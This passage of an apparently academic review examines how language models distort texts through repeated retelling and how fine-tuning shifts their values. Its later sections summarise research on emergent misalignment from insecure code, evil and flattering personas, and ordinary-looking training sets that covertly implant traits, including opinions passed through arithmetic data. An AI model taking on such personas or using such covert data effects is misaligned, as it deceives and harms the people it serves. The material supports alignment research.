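Here $I$ is the intercept of the line and $s$ is its slope. Suppose that texts which start at a difficulty of 8 (roughly, eight years of schooling) end at 11 on average, while texts which start at 18 end at 13. The gap shrinks from 10 to 2, so the slope is 0.2 and the strength is 0.8. The intercept is 9.4, which puts the attractor at 9.4/0.8, or about 11.8. A text at that level would stay there. The strength is 1 if the starting text has no effect on the final one, and 0 if all the differences between starting texts survive.

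The strength describes the combined effect of all 50 retellings. If every retelling had the same effect, a strength of 0.8 would mean that each one closed only about 3% of the remaining distance to the attractor.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Random variation in the measurements can also push the slope below 1, so the differences in strength are more informative than the presence of an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and nearly all chains quickly ended up close to zero toxicity. Positivity, difficulty and length had weaker ones. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Rephrasing is the only one of the tasks that counts as retelling, and it largely preserved the original spread of positive and negative texts.

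A straight line can also misrepresent how a chain behaves. In two of the Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, but the formula gives a single position, which may lie between the clusters, where few texts end up.

Unlike the story studies, Perez and colleagues' study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of its models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. After fine-tuning, the attractor for length was lower and the attractor for difficulty was higher. The attractor for toxicity became stronger but barely moved, because the base models' chains also lost most of their toxicity. So post-training seems to have strengthened a tendency the base models already had.

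In these comparisons, the base model may not have followed the instruction to rephrase, in which case the base and tuned models were doing different tasks. The tuning was also general instruction training, so the results can't show what effect tuning on one community's texts would have.

### Chains that stop without meeting

A chain of retellings can stop changing without moving toward anything. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024), Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues gave ChatGPT 116 human-written short stories about ordinary events and ran each through a chain of three retellings, using the same instructions as in an earlier experiment with human retellers.

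ChatGPT shortened each story sharply the first time and afterwards mostly replaced words with synonyms. When people retold the stories in chains, 55 to 60% of the concepts in each retelling were new. In one story, a lonely older man's wife is often away looking after their grandchild, and he keeps trying to talk politics with the neighbours. By the third human version, the couple fight about politics and the wife prefers to be with her grandson, whereas ChatGPT's third version was nearly the same as its first.

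However, the first version had already lost the neighbours' motive. In the original, they say they have work to do because they want to escape the conversation. ChatGPT wrote that they declined because of work, keeping the detail without its point, much as the Indian readers did with the stag party.

Breithaupt and colleagues attribute the contrast to human creativity, anchored by the story's emotional core. But their human participants retold the story from memory after reading it on the previous page, while ChatGPT had the text in its prompt. Under the compromise formula, this difference alone would produce more change in people's retellings, so the contrast doesn't show that ChatGPT had weaker expectations.

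The emotional ratings are more useful for judging convergence. Independent readers rated how happy each version was. Over three retellings, happy and sad stories stayed about as far apart as they were at the start, in both the human and ChatGPT chains. Although ChatGPT's retellings had stabilized, they had not converged on a common level of happiness.

A model that copies well would behave like this. If it reproduces nearly everything in its prompt, a chain of retellings can settle on almost any tidy story, and which one it settles on depends on the story it started with. However, three steps are few compared with 50, and the stories were ordinary. Breithaupt and colleagues expect different results with culturally unfamiliar stories, as Bartlett found.

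### Instructions and noise

How fast a chain drifts depends partly on the prompt's instructions. In one test, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of studies that use language models to simulate societies, repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed a rumour along a chain. The original prompt told every agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, similarity to the original message fell significantly faster.

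The critique also reports no reliable difference between the chains without the instruction and chains of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but that comparison (p = 0.079) is too uncertain to show that the two behaved alike. The main result is still strong evidence against treating a chain's accuracy as a fixed trait of a model. It also agrees with Gauld and Stephenson's finding that people make fewer errors under strict instructions.

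*The PIMMUR Principles* reports that current models correctly identified the purpose of social simulations from the instructions in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognizes a rumour experiment may write what it has learned such experiments produce. The risk must be especially high for a text as widely discussed as "War of the Ghosts".

Translating a text through another language is another way to vary noise. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Losses accumulated, as they did in the repeated document edits. They were greatest through Thai and generally smallest through French, probably because the models had seen less Thai in training. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the statements in the text still agreed with the original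 after ten rounds.

In one chain through Thai, a news report says that a court fined a lorry driver after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car. After ten rounds, the authorities have fined a bus. After 50, the bus is receiving compensation and there has been an explosion. After 100, a small car receives the compensation. Changing a slab to a rock might be a move toward the familiar, but most of the changes look like misreadings built on earlier misreadings, since hardly anyone expects a bus to be fined.

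These translation chains are still a practical way to test the formula. Translating through Thai adds more noise than translating through French, but the model stays the same, and so does its prior. If the model fills gaps from its prior, a text sent through Thai should end up closer to what the model writes with no source than a text sent through French. Mohamed and colleagues measured how much of the original was lost, but not what the texts came to resemble.

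They also found that with almost no randomness in sampling, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at higher temperatures it kept falling. A model that always gives the same output for the same input will stop changing a text as soon as one round returns it intact. A chain may therefore look stable because of the temperature setting rather than what the model expects. Perez and colleagues found that higher temperatures also strengthened attractors in one Llama model when it rephrased a text or took inspiration from it.

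### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Repeated rewriting matters in practice for AI agents because many of them keep notes on what they have learned and revise those notes after each task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without notes, and had it update its notes after every puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19, so the decline came from the repeated updating and not from the solutions.

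To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues used a larger set of puzzles and restricted what the agent could do with its notes.

| What the agent did | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
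| Kept the original solutions and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

Hiding the old notes while the agent wrote new ones improved its score by 20 points. Bartlett noticed something similar in people, whose first version of a story set the pattern for their later ones. But even the best way of taking notes did worse than keeping the original solutions, so the agent already lost information the first time it summarized them.

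The errors in the notes were fairly consistent. The agent merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and left out the conditions for applying them, so the advice became too general. This resembles the summaries of medical research that dropped the limits of a finding. Zhang and colleagues, citing Bartlett, compare the agent's errors to the way repeated retelling turns memories of particular events into general knowledge. Still, a lesson can become more general without becoming more typical of any community, so this supports the schema account only loosely.

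The problem appeared later in stronger models. Four newer models with full control over their notes all improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak, but it finished at 48%, above the 40% it scored without notes. In a separate test, agents given the choice mostly kept the original examples and rarely summarized them. Those examples were enough for good performance on new puzzles, as Hintzman's argument about stored examples would suggest.

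### What a common end point reveals

Psychologists use chains to measure people's priors, for example in visual memory and musical rhythm, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes. For people, this practice rests on the proof that a chain of Bayesian learners ends up at their shared prior. Inferring the expectations of a language model's community from the last version of a story would need a similar justification.

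But chains also converge when none of the learners in them is Bayesian. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work showing similar dynamics in learners that adjust step by step, much as neural networks do. The essential ingredients are imperfect learning and imperfect reproduction, so convergence alone is not evidence that a model combines a source with a prior.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) points out that in a chain of identical models, each step applies the same operation to the text, and only the text carries over. Any steady bias in that operation will accumulate, whether it is an expectation about graves, a preference for gentle endings, a stored passage that keeps reappearing, or just an instruction to shorten the story.

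Chains can even reach a common end point without being drawn to it. Suppose each retelling has a 5% chance of losing the goat, and a lost goat never returns. After 50 retellings, only about 8% of the chains still have the goat. The rest all lack it, though nothing has pulled them toward flowers. The strong attractor for toxicity might work in the same way, since once a model removes an insult, nothing in its next prompt shows that the insult was there.

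The end point depends on the instructions as well as the model. Perez and colleagues found that chains ended at more positive texts when models continued a text or took inspiration from it than when they rephrased it. A model's training was the same for each task, so the end point can't simply be what its training community expects.

Convergence therefore reveals a stable habit, but a community's prior is only one possible cause. To identify the prior as the cause, an investigator would have to change only the training community and show that the end point moves. Xu and Griffiths came close to this when they taught people a prior before the chains began. None of these experiments with language models did the equivalent, which would be to fine-tune copies of one model on different communities' stories and compare where their chains end.

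## Whether fine-tuning shifts values in the same way

Fine-tuning can also cause value drift, a change during training in the positions a model takes on questions of value. For example, when asked whether a family should kill an animal for a dead relative, a model might give both sides before fine-tuning and a disapproving answer afterwards.

Investigators can check a retelling against its source. If the source has a goat where the retelling has flowers, the retelling is wrong. An opinion about sacrifice has no source, so investigators can only compare it with the same model's earlier answers or with what some group of people think.

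In the compromise formula, the model's answer to a question without a source reflects only the prior mean $m$, while a retelling mixes $m$ with the source. If fine-tuning changes $m$ but not the source's weight $w$, both outputs shift, but the retelling can shift much less. Suppose $m$ moves by 10 points on a scale of disapproval and $w$ is 0.95. The model's stated opinion then moves by 10 points and its retellings by half a point. A large change in values could therefore accompany a distortion too small to notice in a single story.

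A shared mechanism would also require expectation and approval to move together, although people can expect a custom without approving of it. Evidence for such a mechanism would therefore be that retellings change most, and in the same direction as the model's opinions, on the topics where those opinions have changed most.

### Stances at successive checkpoints

Bhatia and colleagues tracked value drift during training by testing checkpoints, or saved copies, of each model. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two popular datasets. WildChat contains people's conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions for everyday tasks, paired with answers.

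The researchers drew the test questions from 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, choosing 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

Averaging over the answers on a topic $T$ gives a probability $v(T)_s$ for each stance $s$. Drift magnitude is the change in that probability between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$, here the start and end of a training stage:

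$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If neutral answers rise from 30% to a peak of 65% and end at 60%, the drift magnitude is 0.30. If they come within the interval of the peak after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift time is 0.1. A noisier measurement has a wider interval, so it tends to give a shorter drift time.

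On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Judging by the size of the dataset, training took about 6,000 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so most of the change had happened by about the first checkpoint, and possibly sooner. Alpaca left the same model's neutral answers almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

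The models moved toward the stance most common in their fine-tuning data, as the schema account predicts. Among the training examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

But "neutral" answers include both refusals to take a position and balanced discussions. In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that learns to decline questions about immigration has learned a way of responding, which fits the trained-style account better than the idea that it has a new view of immigration. Bhatia and colleagues suspect a similar effect with Alpaca, since synthetic training data often favours agreeable answers. A tendency to say yes can't be the whole explanation, because one of their questions asks whether to stop immigration, and a yes to that counts as opposition.

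### Why preference optimization changed little

The researchers next applied preference optimization to the fine-tuned models, using two standard datasets of preferred and rejected answers. They tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and requires only that the preferred answer score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. Stances mostly stayed where supervised fine-tuning had left them. The largest exception was a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action under SimPO.

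They attribute this stability to a small "value gap" in the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so the comparison provided little training signal for changing the model's position.

To test the explanation, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer was always preferred in the other. These are the results for the smaller Llama model after training on WildChat.

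| Method and topic | Rise in support when training preferred support | Rise in opposition when training preferred opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immigration | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| PPO, abortion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO, immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| DPO, abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO, immigration | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| SimPO, abortion | 0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO's large effects show that the earlier stability was due in large part to the standard datasets. The method matters too. PPO hardly moved the model even with a wide value gap, probably because it penalizes moving away from the reference model. Weakening that penalty allowed more drift. Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO amplifies positions the model already leans toward and only partly instils the ones it lacks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the result for abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90.

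If the answers compared in ordinary preference data differ more in style than in position, a model could learn its style from raters' comparisons and its opinions from the example answers. The refusals in WildChat complicate this division, because they are a style learned from examples. The neutrality of essays written with a model's help could have come from either source.

### Whose opinions the models learned

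People wrote the prompts in WildChat, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which are the part that fine-tuning makes more probable. In Alpaca, another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote both the instructions and the answers, starting from 175 examples written by people. The training community therefore consists of whoever trained these earlier models, and their influence reached Llama and Qwen through the text those models wrote.

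Both sets of answers came from one company's models, yet fine-tuning on them shifted the new models in different directions, so the difference between the sets isn't a difference between two cultures. The study shows that a model takes on the stances in its fine-tuning data, which is weaker than showing that it takes on a community's values.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used real people's opinions. They took American survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then fine-tuned three base models on datasets in which one group's share of the answers varied from 0 to 100%. The datasets contained 25 rewordings of each training question, and the researchers left other questions out entirely.

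On questions the training covered, the models exaggerated the mix of answers in their training data. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers, for example, sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. Under the simplest schema account, a model's prior mean would be the average of its training texts, but these models went past that average. When the models reasoned before answering, they stayed close to the training mix.

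The models' answers to the held-out questions moved in the same direction, but less far. Most of that movement came as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, and it levelled off beyond that range. This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning on a group's opinions moves a model toward that group on questions it hasn't trained on. The groups are crude, though, because a majority answer leaves out everyone who disagreed with it.

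The results of further training broadly matched those of Bhatia and colleagues. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set moved even a strongly partisan model back to the middle, while DPO on a balanced set left the model's position nearly unchanged.

### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model harmful more broadly.

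*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, although the training text was nearly identical, so the security holes alone don't explain it. The difference was what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

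*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the explanation closest to a schema. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, so on this account a model fine-tuned on insecure code fills in the rest of that character, much as a visitor to an office may remember books that weren't there.

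There is direct evidence that the character predates fine-tuning. The persona subspace is a small set of directions in a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

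If fine-tuning mainly selects a character that the model learned before fine-tuning, the hypothesis about training communities should predict that the model will express the opinions it associates with people who write such texts, which may differ from those of the actual writers. A model fine-tuned on English stories might move toward a stereotype of the English, even on subjects that the stories never mention.

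In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful conduct spreads from the training data to whatever resembles it, and they reject the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how far each of several hundred test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so this figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer.

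Changing the format of the training data, for example by turning bad medical advice into code with the same content, roughly halved the effect on average. Another test involved finding the direction in a model's activations that made it harmful, then removing it. Removing a medically trained model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. This would be hard to explain if both models had simply switched to the same evil character.

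The comparison with models told to act evil is less convincing. On average, a prompt's distance from the training data made almost no difference to those models, with a correlation of −0.08. But that average combines −0.66 for Olmo with +0.69 for another model. In Olmo, prompting produced nearly the same pattern as fine-tuning.

Each explanation may be right about part of the evidence. Four unrelated subjects shared the persona subspace, but Li and colleagues found that the directions they compared were similar for medical and financial advice and not for medical advice and code. A character might carry over between subjects more easily than between formats. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It adds that measured rates shift substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general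 loss of ability.

### Filling in a period from bird names

A second experiment by Betley and colleagues is closer to Bartlett's subject because it involves no harmful content. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 now-obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

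Bird names contain no information about politics, medicine or transport, so the model must have filled in the rest of the period from what it already knew, as readers did with the short biography that named Hitler. The persona also affects facts and opinions together. One test question is what year it is, which has a right answer, but someone from 1838 would also have different views on marriage or punishment. Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing a single mechanism behind both kinds of change.

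Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, repeated the experiment on two small open models and found that the effect depends on the rest of the training data. In every example with an outdated name, the user was called Michael. After training on 600 of these examples alone, the models gave Michael answers on other subjects that sounded nineteenth-century at most 10% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice made the same request and got a name from the same book that is still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in the other, while other users rarely got such answers. The researchers found that the language model judging the answers was lenient, but leniency alone would not produce so large a difference between users.

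Their explanation is a small regression model. If every example has both a request for a bird and the name Michael, nothing in the data shows which of the two calls for old-fashioned answers. Training favours the request, because it is the larger feature and so needs a smaller change in the weights, and the effect then stays confined to birds. The added examples show that the request alone isn't enough. The share of the trait that appears when Michael asks about something else is

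$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of examples with the trait, $n_c$ is the number of contrasting examples, and $q$ is the similarity of their tasks. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With 5,000 examples that have the trait, and the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for $a$ and 1,500 for $c$, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 20,000 contrasting examples with closely matched tasks ($q = 1$) raises it to about 0.73.

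This only partly competes with the schema explanation. It accounts for when the trait spreads beyond birds, but not for why training on old bird names makes the model adopt other features of their century. It also suggests caution when a model fine-tuned on one community's stories shows no change elsewhere. The model may have tied the community's expectations to the task of writing stories, and mixing in another community's stories might have made those expectations appear in other tasks.

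Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that obvious cues like old bird names aren't necessary. They searched automatically for small, ordinary-looking training sets that produce one of eight behaviours, including the nineteenth-century persona, and found 6,575. The search used one small model, but 85% of the sets for the nineteenth century also worked on all five other models they tried. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of the sets across the eight behaviours and tried to name a behaviour that each set produced. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

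Those results are hard to explain with a schema. A person infers a period from cues that other people could point to, but expert readers can find no such cue in many of these training sets. The effects were often modest, and some didn't reappear when the researchers trained on the same set again. Still, a model can evidently take on a character for reasons that have little to do with what a reader would infer from the text.

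*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports a clearer failure of the schema prediction. Terry trained one copy of a model to always name a favourite sports team from the American South, and another to always name one from a coastal state. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

The values of both models changed in much the same way, without a clear political lean. They became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. On a scale from 0 to 9, both often rated their support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 0, compared with 5 before training.

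Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions, since every training example contained one, or that they had become less coherent. The test was also small, with about 100 examples for each copy and nine questions. Much of the South is coastal, so the two lists may have differed less than their labels suggest. But a sports team points to a region, and the copies showed nothing like the expected regional politics. An old bird name may be a better cue because it points to one period and almost nothing else.

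### Whether stored answers can explain the drift

Memorization seems a poor explanation for opinions on questions that the training data doesn't contain, but it could explain some of the neutral answers. Before fine-tuning, the model in Terry's experiment often explained its ratings by saying that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Such a sentence fits almost any question about values. If WildChat contains it often enough, a model could reproduce it word for word in answer to a question it has never seen, and the judge would record a neutral stance. Counting the neutral answers that consist of these stock refusals would show how much of the 0.38 memorization explains.

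For the same reason, an unfamiliar prompt doesn't guarantee a new answer. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that was asked to continue a sentence about the proper role of government and wrote that some legislators were trying to force socialism on all Americans. That accusation may have appeared in the fine-tuning data even though the prompt didn't.

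Stored wording can't explain the survey results on the held-out questions. The models answered with an option number, so there was no passage to reproduce, and the right number depended on the question. Hintzman's kind of memory could still explain the results. A question about background checks for gun buyers resembles one about banning rifles, and a model could combine stored answers to several similar questions into a position on a new one. That would also explain why answers to the held-out questions shifted less. Holding out whole subjects, such as everything about guns, would be a harder test.

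Liu and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain even with this version. They had partisan teacher models answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, then fine-tuned smaller student models on the answers. The students' opinions moved toward their teachers'. One of the tests includes questions on moral disputes, where an answer could reveal an opinion, but another consists entirely of arithmetic word problems. No stored answer about arithmetic, alone or combined with others, resembles a position on abortion. How the opinions passed to the students is unclear. Earlier work on number lists found that hidden traits pass only between copies of the same base model, yet here they passed from a Llama teacher to students from other model families.

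The insecure-code and bird-name datasets contain nothing that the model could repeat in answer to an ordinary question, so any stored text in its answers would have to come from pretraining. This is plausible, since fine-tuning on Murakami's novels made models reproduce long passages by other writers. A model that answers as if it were the nineteenth century might be reciting books from that period. An investigator could test this by searching its answers for long matches with such books, or by asking it about things that no book of the period discusses.

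Two of the results suggest that storage isn't the main cause, because they show that an example's effect depends on its context. The security-course control changed the models' behavior, though the code was almost the same, and the 600 archaic examples had a small or large effect depending on what accompanied them. A memorization account could fit these results only by explaining why the context changes which texts the model retrieves.

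### The missing comparison

None of these studies had its fine-tuned models retell a story. The model trained on old bird names would be an obvious one to test. Given a present-day story in which a woman phones her doctor, it might replace the call with a letter, or it might keep the call but add disapproval of her travelling alone. If it changed the facts and the judgments together, the case for a single mechanism would be much stronger. If it retold the story faithfully but answered questions like someone from 1838, it might be weighting the source very heavily, and the investigator would have to repeat the test with gaps in the story.

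The summaries of political tweets come closest to testing this, but the researchers didn't ask the models for their own opinions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on a single subject to act as an evil, a flattering or a "hallucinatory" character. The hallucinatory models then confidently made things up on other subjects too, so training a model's conduct can make its factual claims less reliable. But the hypothesis about training communities concerns what a model makes up, and its readiness to make things up doesn't determine that.

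Even the work on human opinions used multiple-choice answers, not the stories, letters and arguments in which a community's expectations and values usually appear together. A comparison would need such texts from at least two communities and would need to measure opinions and retellings at the same checkpoints.

A comparison of the model's retellings and opinions would also need to hold constant whether the model reasons before answering. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning entirely on harmful medical answers cut the share of well-aligned answers to questions about the model's self-interest from 87.8% to 44.8% when the model answered directly. When it reasoned first, the same training lowered the share by only 12 points. An investigator who let a model reason about its opinions but not about its retellings could easily conclude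 that fine-tuning had changed the retellings but not the opinions.

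## An experiment to separate the three accounts

The study below is a proposal, and the results in its worked example are invented. Copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different community's texts, would retell the same unfamiliar stories. The design is a crossover, like that of the wedding letters, because each story contains some customs that fit one copy's training and some that fit another's.

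### Two communities that differ only in their customs

Investigators would invent two communities, A and B, with opposite customs on 40 points. In A, the youngest child inherits and the bride's family pays for the wedding. In B, the eldest child inherits and the groom's family pays. With real communities, investigators could not be sure that a difference came from customs rather than from subject matter, prose style or fame.

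A coin toss would decide which community gets which option, so that neither ends up with all the customs that pretraining makes likely. Ten of the pairs would contrast a mild custom with a harsh one, such as letting a debtor work off a debt versus seizing the debtor's house. Without such pairs, a trained preference for mildness could not affect the results.

The investigators would then prepare 3,000 short texts with blanks for the customs and fill the blanks in three ways to make three training sets with the same people, plots and prose. The first set uses A's customs, the second uses B's, and the third uses a coin toss to choose between them for each blank. The copy given the third set is trained on just as many weddings and wills as the others, but it can't learn who usually pays. If it changes stories toward A as often as copy A does, A's customs aren't the cause of those changes.

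*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) provides a method for creating such texts. For each invented entity, it used 200 to 300 very short documents per language, in forms such as advertisements and forum replies, that stated or merely implied a fact. If each of the 3,000 texts shows four customs, every custom appears in 300 of them. Most of those should show the custom in passing, since people telling a story seldom explain customs such as their rules of inheritance.

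Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) describe the nearest ready-made resource in *FictionalQA*. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, expand each into a fact sheet and write 15 documents about it in styles such as news reports and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote 7,500 questions about the documents. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents, which left 3,036.

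They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents for two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text. On multiple-choice questions about those events, its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. On questions about the other events, which were not in its training data, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 43.4%. So only about half a point of the 13-point gain was specific to the events in the training data.

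Flaws in the questions explain some of the rest. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was among the four choices in almost a third of the questions, regardless of topic, and the model had originally chosen it in about a quarter of the questions it learned to answer. What remains could be something like a schema, a general sense of how these made-up events go.

Giving the communities opposite customs largely solves this problem. Copies A and B read equally artificial texts, so any general gain from reading such texts should affect both, and only the customs can push them in opposite directions. *FictionalQA* has no opposing customs, so the investigators could reuse its method and code but not its documents.

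### Training the copies

All copies would start from the same open pretrained model. The community texts would make up 5% of each training batch, the share Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for fictional text because at 50% or 100% their models memorized wording without any visible period of generalization. Every copy would then go through identical post-training. This order keeps the community texts from overwriting the manner that post-training rewards.

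The investigators would test the copies before and after post-training. The prompt used before post-training would include a few faithful retellings as examples. Changes that appear only after post-training, and in all three copies alike, would support the trained-style account.

Testing both before and after post-training also guards against the possibility that post-training turns text a copy had learned by rote into knowledge it uses generally. Such a copy could look like a memorizer in the first test and like a user of schemas in the second. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect. A model memorized 100 invented books and their authors, with each pair joined only by a meaningless token. After fine-tuning on an ordinary question about a single pair, it could answer differently worded questions about the whole set 75% of the time.

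One set of copies would train on the 3,000 texts three times, and another would train on 100 of them 90 times. The total length and the number of times each custom appears would be the same for both sets, so the comparison would separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

The 3,000 texts must describe different people and events. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) considers whether a developer could easily add diversity by splitting the same prompts into different tokens, and concludes that generalization needs prompts with different meanings. Rewording 100 plots 30 times each would vary the texts more than retokenizing them, but would probably still be a poor substitute for 3,000 plots.

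*FictionalQA* hints at what repetition does. Models trained on 66 of the fact sheets soon predicted them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. The sheets were both few and written as bare lists, so either property could be responsible. This experiment would avoid that ambiguity by using the same kind of text in both sets.

The amount of distortion alone does little to separate the accounts in this comparison, because the schema account also predicts more distortion from a small, uniform training set, since such a set narrows a copy's expectations. The location and wording of the changes are more informative. Customs learned as a schema should appear in kinds of scene that no training text describes, whereas stored passages should stay close to the scenes they came from.

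The training method must also stay the same throughout. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found plagiarism of the training data after full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. It detected none after LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, even with larger models and more duplicated data. The main comparison should therefore use full fine-tuning, where memorization is more likely to appear. A further run with LoRA would help identify other effects, because changes that also appear there are less likely to be copied text.

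**Turning memorization up.** Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, offer a way to vary memorization while the data stays fixed. Their training loss, published in April, is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}$ is the same loss after dividing all the logits by 0.1, which makes the differences between them ten times as large. Suppose only two words are in play and the right one trails by 0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.97 and the sharpened one is 5.0. If the right word leads by 0.5, the losses are 0.47 and 0.007. The added term therefore pushes hard on words the model still gets wrong. (Zhang and Emami describe it as favouring predictions that are already confident, but their formula implies the opposite once the right word has a clear lead.)

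They tested six models on five benchmarks, with 50 examples from each benchmark added to the training data. Raising $\alpha$ improved accuracy on the added examples in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and hardly changed it on the other examples. For one small model answering science questions, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on the added examples and from 63.2% to 64.8% on the rest.

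Another of their checks is puzzling. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The gap in perplexity between unseen and seen examples shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. Zhang and Emami interpret this as stronger memorization, although memorizing the seen examples should normally widen the gap. Anyone who uses the method should first confirm, by asking for exact continuations, that a higher $\alpha$ makes the copies reproduce more of the community texts.

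Even if it does, extra intrusions at a high $\alpha$ would be ambiguous, because the models' outputs also became more alike. The average overlap between continuations of the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53, which could mean narrower expectations and so again fits the schema account. The experiment should therefore check whether the extra intrusions share wording with the training texts. Since $\alpha = 0$ is ordinary training, the method can only add to the memorization already there.

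**When the changes appear.** The investigators would also save checkpoints, because schemas and stored text may develop at different times. In September 2026, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, reported an experiment with an artificial language of 60 words in six categories. Every sentence puts the categories in one of two orders. A model that knows nothing needs 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. One that knows the grammar perfectly, but has no memory of particular sentences, needs

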